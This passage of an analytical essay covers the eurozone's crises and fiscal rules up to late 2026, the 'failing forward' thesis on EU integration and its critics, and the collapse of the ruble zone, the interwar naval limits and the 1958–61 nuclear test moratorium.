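| March 2012 | Second Greek programme, with a 53.5% cut in the face value of privately held bonds | €130 billion in new money |
| July 2012 | Loans to rescue Spanish banks, of which Spain used about €41 billion | up to €100 billion |
| September 2012 | ECB pledge to buy government bonds | no limit |
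| September 2012 | Treaty establishing a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, takes effect | €500 billion |

The no-bailout article stayed in force throughout. Members lent Greece money to pay its debts rather than taking them over. In November 2012 the Court of Justice accepted that distinction for the permanent fund, because borrowers remained responsible for their debts and had to meet strict conditions. The duty therefore held in law, but in May 2010 it had lost credibility as a warning to lenders that nobody would help. The losses that private holders of Greek bonds took in 2012 restored some of that credibility.

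Creditor countries wanted tighter rules in return for their money. Under laws in force since December 2011, certain sanctions that the Commission recommends against euro members take effect unless a weighted majority of ministers votes to stop them. This reversed the voting rule that had protected France and Germany. The Fiscal Compact, which 25 states signed in March 2012, required members to write into national law a limit on the structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the business cycle), normally 0.5% of GDP.

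The budget rules had become stricter on paper, but when the Council found in 2016 that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits, it set their fines at zero. Almost every member exceeded the 3% deficit limit in 2009, and the Council did not close the last deficit procedure from the crisis years, Spain's, until June 2019.

Integration deepened more clearly in banking. Leaders agreed in June 2012 to break the link between weak banks and weak governments. The ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014, and a common fund for winding up failing banks, paid for by the banks, began work in 2016 with a target of roughly €80 billion. The missing part was common deposit insurance. In a panic, a euro in a Greek bank is safer if all members insure it than if only Greece does. The Commission proposed this in November 2015, but ten years later governments had still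 not agreed to it. Germany feared paying for other countries' banks, which hold a lot of their own governments' bonds, and Italy resisted limits on those holdings.

None of the loan programmes ended the panic. The ECB had been buying government bonds from investors since May 2010, eventually about €220 billion of them, but it described the purchases as limited and temporary. Yields (the annual return investors demand) kept climbing in Spain and Italy. On 26 July 2012, after Spain's ten-year yield had reached about 7.6%, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of a government's shorter-term bonds if that government accepted a programme with the permanent rescue fund.

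Spain's yield fell to about 5.3% by the end of the year and to about 4% a year later. Italy's fell from about 6.6% in July to 4.5% in December. The ECB had not bought any bonds under the new scheme. Other things also helped, including the permanent fund and the loans to Spanish banks. But yields began to drop within days of Draghi's speech, while both countries' debts were still growing relative to GDP. This is what we would expect if De Grauwe was right. The unlimited promise also achieved more than the earlier, limited bond purchases, which had totaled €220 billion.

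The pledge is the strongest case of deepening in the eurozone's history. It didn't come from a treaty, and the institution that made it had to defend it in court for almost three years. The 2016 article *Failing Forward?* turned this sequence of partial repairs into a general thesis, but also called the economic results of the repairs catastrophic for people in many of the affected countries.

### What Greece bore

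Greek output fell by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013, and unemployment passed 27%. In return for the loans, successive governments cut wages, pensions and public services and raised taxes. Much of the loan money went straight to Greece's creditors, many of them banks in France and Germany. The IMF concluded in its own 2013 review that the delay in reducing the debt had let private lenders withdraw while taxpayers in other countries took their place.

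In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that had promised to end the programme. Talks with the creditors failed, and at the end of June the government called a referendum on their terms. The ECB then refused to increase emergency lending to Greek banks. The banks closed on 29 June, and when cash machines reopened people could withdraw €60 a day. On 30 June the programme expired and Greece missed a payment to the IMF. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. Germany's finance ministry circulated a paper proposing a "time-out" from the euro of at least five years. After an all-night summit, the Greek government accepted conditions at least as harsh as the ones voters had rejected, and a third programme of up to €86 billion followed in August.

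The ECB's pledge had not protected Greece, which could not borrow from private lenders and was in dispute with the creditors whose approval the pledge required. A backstop with conditions can make a threat of exclusion more powerful, since a country that loses the backstop may also lose the currency. By the time Greece completed the programme in August 2018, its obligations to the creditors had mostly held, although they were harsher than any that France or Germany had escaped in 2003, and Greece had stayed in the euro.

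### A pandemic and a war

The next shock, the Covid-19 pandemic, hit every member at once and was no member's fault. In March 2020 finance ministers suspended the normal budget adjustments for all member states by activating a general escape clause from the 2011 reforms. The ECB began a new bond-buying scheme that grew to €1.85 trillion. In July leaders agreed that the EU would borrow €750 billion (in 2018 prices) and pass it on to member states, just over half of it as grants. Germany had long opposed joint borrowing on that scale.

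The suspension lasted until the end of 2023, and new rules took effect in April 2024. They kept the 3% and 60% limits but centre on a path for public spending that each government agrees for four or five years. A government can spread its adjustment over up to seven years. The reform dropped the requirement to cut debt above 60% by a twentieth each year. It also made fines smaller, in the hope that ministers would be willing to impose them.

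The 3% limit had therefore bent in the full sense, because the suspension ended and in July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. The debt-reduction duty fractured, but it had never worked, and it had required implausibly large surpluses from countries like Italy. Joint borrowing was a temporary deepening. Leaders created it as a one-off, and its main spending programme is due to make its last payments by the end of December 2026.

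Russia's war against Ukraine and doubts about American protection led the EU to suspend its budget rules again in 2025, this time for individual countries. A national escape clause lets a government exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for defence, from 2025 to 2028. Eighteen states had activated it by October 2026 (Heimberger, *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, 2026). Italy became the nineteenth to apply, and the Commission supported its request (Xinhua, *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026). The EU also agreed in May 2025 to borrow up to €150 billion and lend it to governments for joint arms purchases.

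Unlike the 2003 suspension, this clause has a legal basis, a ceiling and an end date, and the Council has to approve each use. The 1.5% ceiling has held so far, but the list of eligible spending has grown. Since June 2026 governments have also been able to use up to 0.3% of GDP a year within that ceiling for some measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels.

Whether the rules have loosened temporarily or are slowly breaking down will depend on what governments do after 2028. Heimberger expects them to face pressure then to raise taxes or cut other spending, and suggests that some heavily indebted states held back from using the clause because they foresaw this. Contracts that governments sign before the deadline remain eligible even if the payments come later, so part of the extra spending will continue after the clause expires.

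### The position in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Commission published its assessment of the 2027 budgets. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) lists eight euro members, including France and Italy, whose plans complied, two at risk of not complying, and six at risk of missing the rules by a material margin. Of the ten deficit procedures open against EU countries, the Commission kept eight on hold and proposed to step up the other two, against Bulgaria and Hungary. It also decided that a procedure against Germany was not warranted for now, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026). A year earlier, higher military spending had accounted for all of Germany's overrun, Agence Europe reported.

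The eight procedures in abeyance include those of Slovakia and Austria, and abeyance now legally means that the country is following the Council's recommendation. Both facts weigh against the suspicion, natural after 2003, that large countries are treated leniently.

A better criticism, in line with Downs and colleagues, is that compliance requires so little. Belgium's planned spending growth for 2027 is 3.1%, above its ceiling of 2.5%, but the defence clause covers the difference. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) explains that Belgium therefore complies, even though the Commission expects its deficit to reach 5.7% of GDP in 2028 without new measures. The same article notes that no member state has ever been fined or lost EU funds under the procedure.

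Lenders were more worried about France, whose debt was 119.1% of GDP in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *BBH Says French Bond Spread Nears Its 2011 High Estimate* (2026). On 22 October the yield on its ten-year bonds passed 5.1%, the highest since 2002. BNN Bloomberg's *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026) reported that the gap over Germany's yield had reached 1.74 percentage points, the widest since November 2011. France was struggling to pass a budget amid street protests, with a presidential election due in 2027.

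With growth of 3%, a country with France's debt can run a deficit of about 3.5% of GDP before its debt ratio starts to rise. *Paris vis-à-vis “Double Tightening”*, a market newsletter (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026), reports that the French government was planning cuts of €54 billion to bring its deficit down from 5.4% to 5%. Even if the plan succeeded, the debt ratio would rise by about 1.5 points a year. This is a serious but slow problem, much closer to the calm cases in the table than to Greece in 2010.

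Since July 2022 the ECB has been able to buy the bonds of a country in this position if it faces "unwarranted, disorderly" market pressure, without first requiring a rescue programme. One criterion is compliance with the budget rules, but a country in a deficit procedure can still qualify unless the Council has found that it failed to take effective action. The Commission's verdicts therefore matter more than the fines did. The Commission may also find it harder to judge honestly, because a finding against France could make the country ineligible for ECB bond purchases in the middle of a panic.

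The ECB has not been eager to step in. Its president, Christine Lagarde, made clear in October that the first steps had to come from Paris, as Euronews' *Could France's bond turmoil force the ECB's hand?* (2026) reported. A lender of last resort would say this whether it wanted to keep governments careful or did not intend to help, so investors have to guess. On 3 December the gap briefly fell to a two-month low after a pro-business candidate gained in the presidential polls, according to Euronews' *French bonds rally as David Lisnard gains in presidential polls* (2026). Investors had revised their view of who might manage France's debt, though the debt itself had not changed that week.

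## The failing-forward thesis and its critics

The eurozone's members built most of their backstop during an emergency, in pieces that many of them knew were too small. In *Failing Forward?*, the political scientists Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier argued that European cooperation often grows this way. Incomplete agreements lead to crises, and governments respond with reforms that deepen cooperation but are also incomplete. If the pattern is general, a weak agreement may be worth signing despite its obvious gaps, because governments will close some of them in a later crisis.

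### The argument and its sources

The argument has five premises:

1. Governments want different things, so they settle for the least that all of them can accept.
2. The resulting agreement is incomplete, because it lacks powers or money that the problem requires.
3. These gaps help to cause a crisis.
4. Governments repair the agreement because unwinding it would cost more, but again they do only the least they can all accept.
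5. The repairs accumulate, and cooperation deepens over several rounds.

Jones and colleagues give an example of how one repair can lead to the next crisis. In December 2011 the ECB offered banks cheap long-term loans, which calmed the market for Spanish and Italian government bonds. But the loans tied weak banks and weak governments more closely together, and the panic returned the following summer. Leaders then agreed on a common bank supervisor, partly so that the permanent rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks. Governments refused to use that option for Cyprus's banks in 2013, and the fund never used it anywhere. But the supervisor stayed, so banking cooperation deepened even though the reform missed one of its main aims.

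The thesis combines two older theories that scholars had usually treated as rivals. One of them, liberal intergovernmentalism, explains European cooperation as a series of bargains between governments. *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik, 2018) sets out a version in which domestic groups shape what each government wants, and a government's bargaining power depends on how well it would do without a deal. Governments then create common institutions to hold each other to the bargain.

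Neofunctionalism puts more weight on the effects of earlier cooperation. Banks and firms build links across borders, officials in the common institutions press for more authority, and problems in one policy area spill over into others. All of this makes cooperation harder to reverse. Jones and colleagues use liberal intergovernmentalism to explain why each emergency deal is so limited, and neofunctionalism to explain why the deals accumulate.

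### Do governments agree only on the minimum?

Moravcsik himself has dropped the assumption that governments settle for the lowest common denominator. He now uses the Nash bargaining model, in which a government that could manage well without a deal wins concessions, but may accept more than its preferred minimum if the others make it worthwhile.

The EU's pandemic recovery fund fits this better. In May 2020 France and Germany proposed €500 billion in grants, but Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden would accept only loans, so the lowest common denominator was no grants. In July leaders agreed on €390 billion in grants, and five countries kept rebates on their payments to the EU budget. Howarth and Quaglia (2021), in *Failing forward in Economic and Monetary Union*, defend the thesis but concede that such deals go beyond the minimum. This barely weakens the thesis, because its later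 premises require only that the agreement be incomplete.

Martin Rhodes, a political scientist at the University of Denver, objects that even this understates what the EU did. He compared the EU's first year of the pandemic with that of the United States, where poor leadership, polarization and gridlock hampered the response. He argues that the EU showed it could innovate and build new institutions, which is far from failing forward.

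Howarth and Quaglia looked at the same months and found the EU's financial support inadequate in its speed, size and likely long-term effect. Governments needed money from March 2020, but the recovery fund would not pay its first grants until 2021, and that year's payments to eurozone countries would be just over 0.2% of eurozone GDP. The grants totaled about 2.5% of eurozone GDP, while the ECB's president had spoken of extra funding needs of around 10%. The fund was also temporary, and leaders had not agreed on new taxes to repay its debts.

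The older rescue fund did even less. It offered up to €240 billion in loans for health costs, with almost no conditions, but no eurozone government was willing to borrow. Southern governments already had high debts, and they associated the fund with the harsh programmes of the previous crisis. A backstop may be of little help if parties are ashamed to use it. An effective emergency measure can also delay a more complete repair. Howarth and Quaglia note that the ECB's bond purchases, which did most to keep the eurozone stable, reduced the pressure on governments to agree on something larger.

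Rhodes and his opponents disagree partly because he compares the EU with another large federation, while they compare it with what a currency union needs. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier answered their critics in the introduction to a 2021 special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy*, also titled *Failing Forward?*. They admit there may be no objective definition of a complete arrangement, and propose judging an agreement against the problem it was meant to solve. By that standard, Howarth and Quaglia have the better case. Later events also seem to favor them, since under its 2025 scheme for joint arms purchases the EU borrowed again but offered governments only loans. Rhodes is still right that the members went much further in 2020 than in 2010.

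The gaps may also be deliberate. Shawn Donnelly, another contributor to the special issue, argues that the EU's strongest members insist on agreements that suit their own preferences, and work outside the EU's treaties when they can't get such agreements within them. His example is the permanent rescue fund. A crisis may therefore not be enough to close a gap that a powerful party wants to keep.

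### Where the crises come from

Jones and colleagues accept that the collapse of risky American home loans may have triggered the euro crisis, but they call the failures "homegrown" because the single market had let banks outgrow the national budgets that backed them. Howarth and Quaglia make a similar argument about the pandemic. The virus was an outside shock, but an incomplete currency union made its economic effects worse and more unequal.

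This replaces the claim that incompleteness causes crises with the weaker claim that it amplifies them. Testing the weaker claim requires a comparison with a similar party that faces the same shock without the same gap. Paul De Grauwe's comparison of Spain with Britain, described above, does this fairly well for the euro crisis.

The evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. Howarth and Quaglia report that the gap between the highest and lowest public debt among the five largest eurozone economies widened from 86 percentage points of GDP in 2019 to 94 in the third quarter of 2020. But their figures also show that the gap in unemployment rates narrowed from 11.2 percentage points to 10.3. Italy would have borrowed heavily in a pandemic under almost any currency arrangement, so the wider debt gap proves little by itself.

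Hindsight is another danger, because almost any agreement that breaks down will later seem to have had a fatal gap. Howarth and Quaglia guard against this by reserving the term for failures that result from a design flaw many officials and experts had recognized in advance. The euro easily passes this test, since critics such as Godley published warnings in 1992.

### The migration crisis

Two months after Greece accepted its third loan programme, Europe's refugee crisis was at its height, and it ended very differently from the debt crisis. Most EU states belong to the Schengen area, where people can cross internal borders without checks, but each state still guarded its own part of the outer border and ran its own asylum system. Under the Dublin rules, the country where an asylum-seeker first applied, usually the country of arrival, was normally responsible for the claim. Greece and Italy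 therefore carried most of the burden, and no system existed for sharing it.

In 2015 the number of asylum-seekers in the EU doubled to almost 1.3 million. Greece and Italy stopped registering many of them and let them travel north. Germany accepted Syrians stuck on the route through the Balkans, then brought back border checks in September, as did several other countries. Soon after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, Jones and colleagues wrote in Good Authority's *Is Europe failing, or is it ‘failing forward’?* that they still hoped people might one day see this crisis as the trigger for major progress.

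Schimmelfennig, in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, found that integration had not deepened substantially by mid-2017. Governments had agreed to relocate up to 160,000 refugees but had moved only about an eighth of them, and they had rejected permanent quotas. The EU's border agency, Frontex, had more staff and money, but governments refused to let it send guards to a country without that country's consent. Instead, if a state failed to cooperate with Frontex, the others could restore checks at their borders with that state. The most effective common measure was an agreement with a non-member, Turkey, which promised in March 2016 to restrict crossings in return for aid.

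Both crises began with an external shock, exposed gaps governments already knew about, set governments against each other and dominated national politics. Schimmelfennig attributes the different results mainly to the cost of breaking up. The Swiss bank UBS estimated in 2011 that leaving the euro would cost a weak member 40–50% of GDP in the first year, and a strong one like Germany 20–25%. Even pessimistic estimates of the annual cost of losing Schengen were about 0.2% of GDP.

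A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a repair costs a government c and lowers the probability of break-up by q, and break-up would cost that government L. If it considers only its own interests, it should support the repair when

q × L > c.

If a euro break-up would have cost Germany 20% of GDP, a repair costing it 2% of GDP was worth paying for as long as it cut the risk by more than 10 percentage points. Only 0.2% of GDP a year was at stake in Schengen, so a repair costing 0.1% a year would have had to cut the risk by more than 50 points. The UBS figures are rough and date from the middle of the panic, but the difference between the two potential losses would still be large even if those figures were ten times too high.

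In the euro crisis, governments were therefore playing what game theorists call chicken. Each wanted the others to pay, but all preferred paying to a collapse. In the migration crisis, countries away from the main routes were better off refusing to take refugees whatever the others did. Countries on the routes could also protect themselves by building fences or helping people move on, whereas no indebted government could on its own stop a run on its bonds. Schengen's rules also allowed temporary border checks, in some circumstances for up to two years, so governments could depart from open borders without reforming the agreement.

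The central institutions also differed. The ECB could create money and act on its own authority, while Frontex depended on governments for staff and permission. Schimmelfennig treats this difference as a contributing cause. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the cost of break-up, because the euro had both a strong central institution and a high cost of break-up, and Schengen had neither.

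Moravcsik disputes that the migration response failed. Governments wanted fewer arrivals, he argues, and by 2018 they had cut irregular Mediterranean crossings roughly tenfold. He considers the quota scheme impractical and the border checks a small sacrifice. He deplores the border closures but thinks scholars should judge a policy by what governments and voters wanted from it. Governments that achieved their main aim by shifting the burden onto outsiders had little reason to deepen their own agreement.

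In May 2024 the EU adopted a new asylum pact, with most rules due to apply from June 2026. Members must help the countries under most pressure, but can choose between taking in asylum-seekers, paying money and offering other support. A defender of the thesis could count this as deeper integration, though it came nine years late and was again incomplete. But the thesis would then need a time limit, because almost any agreement that survives will eventually change.

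### Survivors and failures

The eurozone survived, and scholars who build a theory from survivors can mistake luck for a mechanism. Suppose 100 agreements each face four crises, and each crisis has a 70% chance of leading to a repair and a 30% chance of destroying the agreement. Only about 24 agreements would survive. A scholar who studied those 24 would find that every crisis had led to a repair, even though about 30% of all crises had destroyed an agreement.

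The 2021 special issue partly answers this objection by looking well beyond the euro. EU enlargement fitted the pattern. Competition policy fitted it in a modified form, because the Commission gained strength while handing much of the enforcement back to national authorities. In trade, repeated disputes over the EU's powers led to deeper cooperation without any threat to the union's survival. Reforms to civilian and military missions also progressed, but officials often learned from disappointing results rather than reacting to a breakdown. Public health may be another example. *The COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) describes how the EU's role developed through scandals over thalidomide, HIV-infected blood and "mad cow disease".

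The pattern was much weaker in the EU's policy towards its eastern neighbors, where the EU had little authority, governments disagreed about the final aim, and the crises came from outside. It did not hold in the dispute over courts and democracy in Hungary and Poland. Governments and EU officials who opposed stronger action justified doing nothing, and Jones and colleagues accept the verdict that the EU "failed to fail forward".

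Britain's departure from the EU is the clearest case of break-up. Lisa Conant traces it partly to EU citizenship, which gave people incomplete rights outside their own country. Gaps in those rights led to lawsuits, and European judges extended the rights, as the thesis would predict. But the extensions provoked a backlash that helped the Leave campaign. The remaining gaps let the British government exclude millions of affected people from the referendum, including EU nationals living in Britain.

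Britain left the single market and the customs union at the end of 2020 despite the high cost. In 2018 Moravcsik had expected it to stay close to its existing arrangements in practice, because a clean break would be too expensive. Leaving was cheaper for Britain than it would have been for Greece, because Britain had never adopted the euro, but its voters and leaders also accepted economic losses that most forecasters had warned them about.

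More broadly, Moravcsik argues that the euro is a special case. Finance adapted deeply to the single currency, and a country either uses it or doesn't, so governments can't easily loosen the arrangement. In most other areas, he argues, they have kept enough flexibility to adjust or avoid rules they dislike. He doubts that many members would join the euro again if they could choose again. On this view, moving forward, in the thesis's sense, may sometimes mean being unable to leave a bad agreement.

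Jones and colleagues now describe failing forward as one pattern among several. They deny that every incomplete agreement must fail or deepen, and add that deeper cooperation need not be better. This more modest claim is more believable than a general law, but it is harder to refute, since a case that doesn't fit can be assigned to another pattern. The thesis makes a testable prediction only if they specify the conditions under which failing forward should occur.

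### What repeated rescue costs

Jones and colleagues warned from the beginning that the pattern could undermine itself. In their 2016 article, they argued that the perception of an EU always in crisis was weakening popular support for it. They repeated the warning in Good Authority, adding that repeated policy failures make leaders look incompetent and that several crises at once might overwhelm them.

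The record since then is mixed. Trust in the EU fell towards historic lows at the height of the euro crisis, recovered briefly, and fell again in late 2015, according to surveys that Schimmelfennig cites. But by 2021 support for both the EU and the euro had risen again. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this partly contradicts their expectations, though they still worry about the long term. Averages can also hide damage in individual countries, which matters because each government needs consent from its own parliament and voters, and one country's refusal may be enough to block a repair.

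It may also be hard to tell when public consent is running out. Each successful rescue is evidence that leaders can manage another, until voters in some important country refuse to support one. In the repeated-game model described earlier, the prospect of more painful rescues would lower the value of staying in the agreement, even if every rescue so far has worked.

### Conditions that can be checked elsewhere

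Jones and colleagues propose that failing forward is more likely under three conditions. First, the crisis affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the arrangement's survival. Second, common institutions already have some authority in the field, but not complete control. Third, the agreement is hard to unwind. The other conditions in the table come from Howarth and Quaglia's point about known flaws, Schimmelfennig's comparison and the warning about public consent.

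| Condition | Question to ask | Euro, 2010–2012 | Asylum, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gap | Had officials or experts described the flaw before the crisis? | Yes | Yes |
| Intense crisis | Does it affect most parties, look unfamiliar and threaten the agreement's survival? | Yes | Partly, as many countries were off the routes |
| Costly break-up | Would even the least affected party lose more from break-up than from paying its share of the repair? | Yes | No |
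| No easy substitute | Are parties unable to suspend the duty or protect themselves alone? | Yes | No |
| Capable center | Does a common body already have some authority and the means to use it? | Yes, the ECB | No |
| Consent | Can leaders get the repair through parliaments and past voters? | Yes, with difficulty | Not for permanent quotas |

The common body can differ from crisis to crisis. *Failing Forward in European Economic Governance* (Abels, 2025) finds that the eurozone's finance ministers drove reform during the euro crisis, while the Commission played a larger part in the pandemic. Which institution acts seems to matter less than whether one can act before every party has agreed on a permanent solution.

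To use the table as a test, an observer must answer its questions before the outcome is known and set a deadline, perhaps five years. If all the answers are yes, the thesis predicts a repair that leaves the agreement stronger but still incomplete. A break-up, or no reform by the deadline, would count against the thesis. So would finding that agreements deepened just as often when exit was easy and no common body could act, because the conditions would then not explain the deepening.

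## Agreements that collapsed under a shock

The fifteen states that emerged from the Soviet Union in December 1991 inherited the ruble as a common currency. Two years later, only Tajikistan still shared it with Russia. The members had tried several times to complete their agreement and failed. Limits on navies between the world wars and a voluntary halt to nuclear tests also collapsed. The parties to both were military rivals, as the leading AI powers are.

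### The ruble area, 1992–1993

Households in the ruble area used banknotes, which only Russia could print because all the presses were there. State enterprises paid one another through bank accounts. Each republic had turned its branch of the Soviet State Bank into a central bank, so fifteen central banks could create money in these accounts by lending it. Granville (2016), in *Lessons from the Collapse of the Ruble Zone*, points out that nobody had designed this arrangement. The members had separate budgets and no bond markets, so a government with a deficit had to cover it with new credit.

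*The Disintegration of the Soviet Union* (Gros, 2022) gives the example of a republic that supplies 5% of the area's credit. If it doubles its lending, total credit rises by only 5%, and everyone shares the resulting inflation. The table extends the example to larger members, assuming prices rise in proportion to total credit.

| Who doubles its credit | Rise in prices everywhere | Change in what that member's credit can buy |
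|---|---|---|
| A member with 5% of the total | 5% | +90% |
| A member with 20% | 20% | +67% |
| A member with 60% | 60% | +25% |
| Everyone | 100% | None |

Small members of the ruble zone gain most from lending too much. A member that issues 5% of the zone's credit loses almost half its purchasing power if it holds back while all the others double their lending. *Departures from the Ruble Zone* (Goldberg, Ickes and Ryterman, 1994) treats this as a game in which each central bank does best by expanding credit faster than the average. They cannot all do so, and their attempts lead to hyperinflation.

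The shock came in January 1992, when Russia freed most prices and consumer prices more than tripled within a month. Russia also ran short of banknotes and sent few to the other members, some of which began printing coupons. But Russian banks still automatically accepted payments from bank accounts in other member states, so credit created in Ukraine could buy Russian goods.

In May, representatives of all fifteen central banks met in Tashkent to agree on joint control of credit. Russia wanted votes in proportion to economic size, while the others wanted one vote each. According to Gros, an agreement that month on a joint council made the council's decisions binding only on members that agreed to be bound. *After the Fall*, part of the IMF's official history, records that several delegations refused to sign the Tashkent communiqué. In early June, Russia's representative told the IMF's head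 that his country would not sacrifice its reforms for foreign countries.

Estonia left later that month. Ukraine roughly doubled its money supply, without consulting Russia, to clear debts between its enterprises. So from 1 July, Russia's central bank accepted payments from other members only up to the balance in their Moscow accounts plus an agreed credit line. A ruble in a Ukrainian bank was soon worth less than one in a Russian bank.

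These limits might have contained the problem, but Russian factories wanted to keep selling to customers who could not pay. By the end of August, a new central bank chairman, Viktor Gerashchenko, was lending freely again. Russia had agreed with the IMF to lend the other members at most 215 billion rubles more in the second half of 1992. By Granville's figures, the actual increase was 1,220 billion, nearly six times as much. By December, the outstanding loans equaled 8.5% of Russian GDP, and *Post-Communist Transition and Monetary Disintegration* (Dabrowski, 2016) estimates that banknotes supplied to the other members came to another 2%.

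Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine left during the second half of 1992 and Kyrgyzstan in May 1993. Russia abolished the central bank loans in April 1993, and the remaining members turned to banknotes. They received 674 billion rubles in notes in the second quarter, up from 97 billion in the first. On 24 July Gerashchenko's bank announced that it would withdraw all notes issued before 1993. The other members held notes that would soon be worthless in Russia and had no assured supply of new ones.

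In September 1993, Russia and five other states signed an agreement to build a "new style" ruble area. In October, Russia set out its terms for supplying new notes. Members would have to borrow the notes at 210% annual interest, back half of them with gold or hard currency, and promise not to introduce their own currencies for five years. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan introduced their own currencies within weeks, and most of the others followed by early 1994.

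Gros argues that Russia created most of its inflation at home, contrary to the usual view that the other members' lending drove it. In the other members except Ukraine, the money supply grew no faster than in Russia in 1992, and wages fell relative to Russian wages. After July, Russia could also have refused to lend. Dabrowski reports that loans to the other central banks made up 22% of the growth in Russian central bank credit that year. This supports Gros's view, but the loans were still a large drain and gave Russia a strong reason to end the arrangement. The IMF's history describes Russia's refusal to share control as the most important cause of the collapse.

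Prices rose by 35% in Latvia in 1993, by 840% in Russia and by more than 10,000% in Ukraine. Dabrowski concludes that the states that left the ruble zone first suffered less from instability. But Ukraine also left early, so the benefit depended on how a government used its independence.

Leaving the union was expensive for members that imported oil, because Russia charged countries outside it two to five times as much for oil, at least in principle. But Russia could save money by ending the union, so the only member able to provide a backstop had the least reason to preserve it. The eurozone had a common central bank that no single government controlled, and that bank could provide a backstop.

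### Naval limits between the wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were spending heavily to outbuild one another in battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, which limited aircraft carriers and capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The capital-ship figures below are the long-term ceilings in the official British text, FCDO (1924).

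| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital-ship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

The parties scrapped many ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so much of the competition moved to them.

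Governments had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and what its dimensions and displacement would be, but there were no inspectors to check. A battleship took years to build in a dockyard that foreign naval attachés could watch, so the number of ships was hard to hide, but their weight was much easier to misreport. Italy declared two battleships begun in 1934 at 35,000 tons each, but they each displaced more than 40,000.

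Japan had asked for 70% of American strength and received 60%. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that, in return, the United States and Britain pledged not to turn their Pacific islands into bases for challenging Japan. The extra ten percentage points would have allowed Japan another 52,500 tons, enough for one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Yet Japanese planners thought this difference could decide a war. They assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength. At a ratio of 60%, the US fleet would be 1.67 times as strong as Japan's, and at 70% only 1.43 times.

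Rivalry made the agreement fragile because a government that expects to fight another signatory cares most about the ratio between their fleets. Equal percentage cuts save everyone money but leave that ratio unchanged. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought the limits favored Japan because it could not win a building race against American industry. *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him as saying, "It is a treaty to restrict the other parties." Other officers saw the ratio as a humiliation and a military danger.

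A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. It also capped American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy refused those caps, so the other three added a clause, much like the competitor clauses in AI companies' policies, that let any of them build more if an outsider's new ships threatened its security.

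The shock was a change in Japan's politics and foreign policy. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, in November 1930, after a bitter dispute over the London treaty. The Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933, and the navy forced out many officers who had supported the limits. In talks in 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and they refused. On 29 December, it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington Treaty.

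Japan walked out of a further conference in January 1936. That March, the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not their total tonnage. Italy initially declined to join. The older limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain began building two battleships the next day, and later in 1937 Japan secretly began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Japan would not reveal its plans, so in 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised their treaty's limit on battleships to 45,000 tons.

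The three largest navies had kept the battleship limits for almost fifteen years, and Japan left them lawfully. The obligation to observe them still broke down, because nobody restored it. Yamamoto's prediction also proved right. In 1940 the US Congress approved expanding the navy by about 70%, and Japanese planners came to expect that their fleet would fall to roughly 30% of American strength by 1944, half the ratio they had rejected.

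### The halt to nuclear tests

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was unilaterally stopping nuclear tests. It had just completed a large series, while the United States and Britain still had tests planned. The announcement still put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began. All three nuclear powers had stopped testing after a last round of Soviet tests in early November.

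The moratorium consisted of separate announcements, with no common text, inspectors or agreed end date. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev promised not to resume unless the West did. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Talks on a permanent ban stalled over how to check for underground tests, which could resemble small earthquakes. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections after the United States suggested 20. The moratorium had critics in Washington by the time Kennedy took office in January 1961. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that whether to resume testing dominated his administration's early arms control discussions. A Gallup poll in July found that Americans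 favored testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

In June 1961 Khrushchev renewed his demand that Western troops leave West Berlin. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. At the end of the month the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. The test series included the largest bomb ever tested, with a yield of at least 50 megatons. The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, while the University of Groningen's *Approaches toward world peace* puts the series at about 50.

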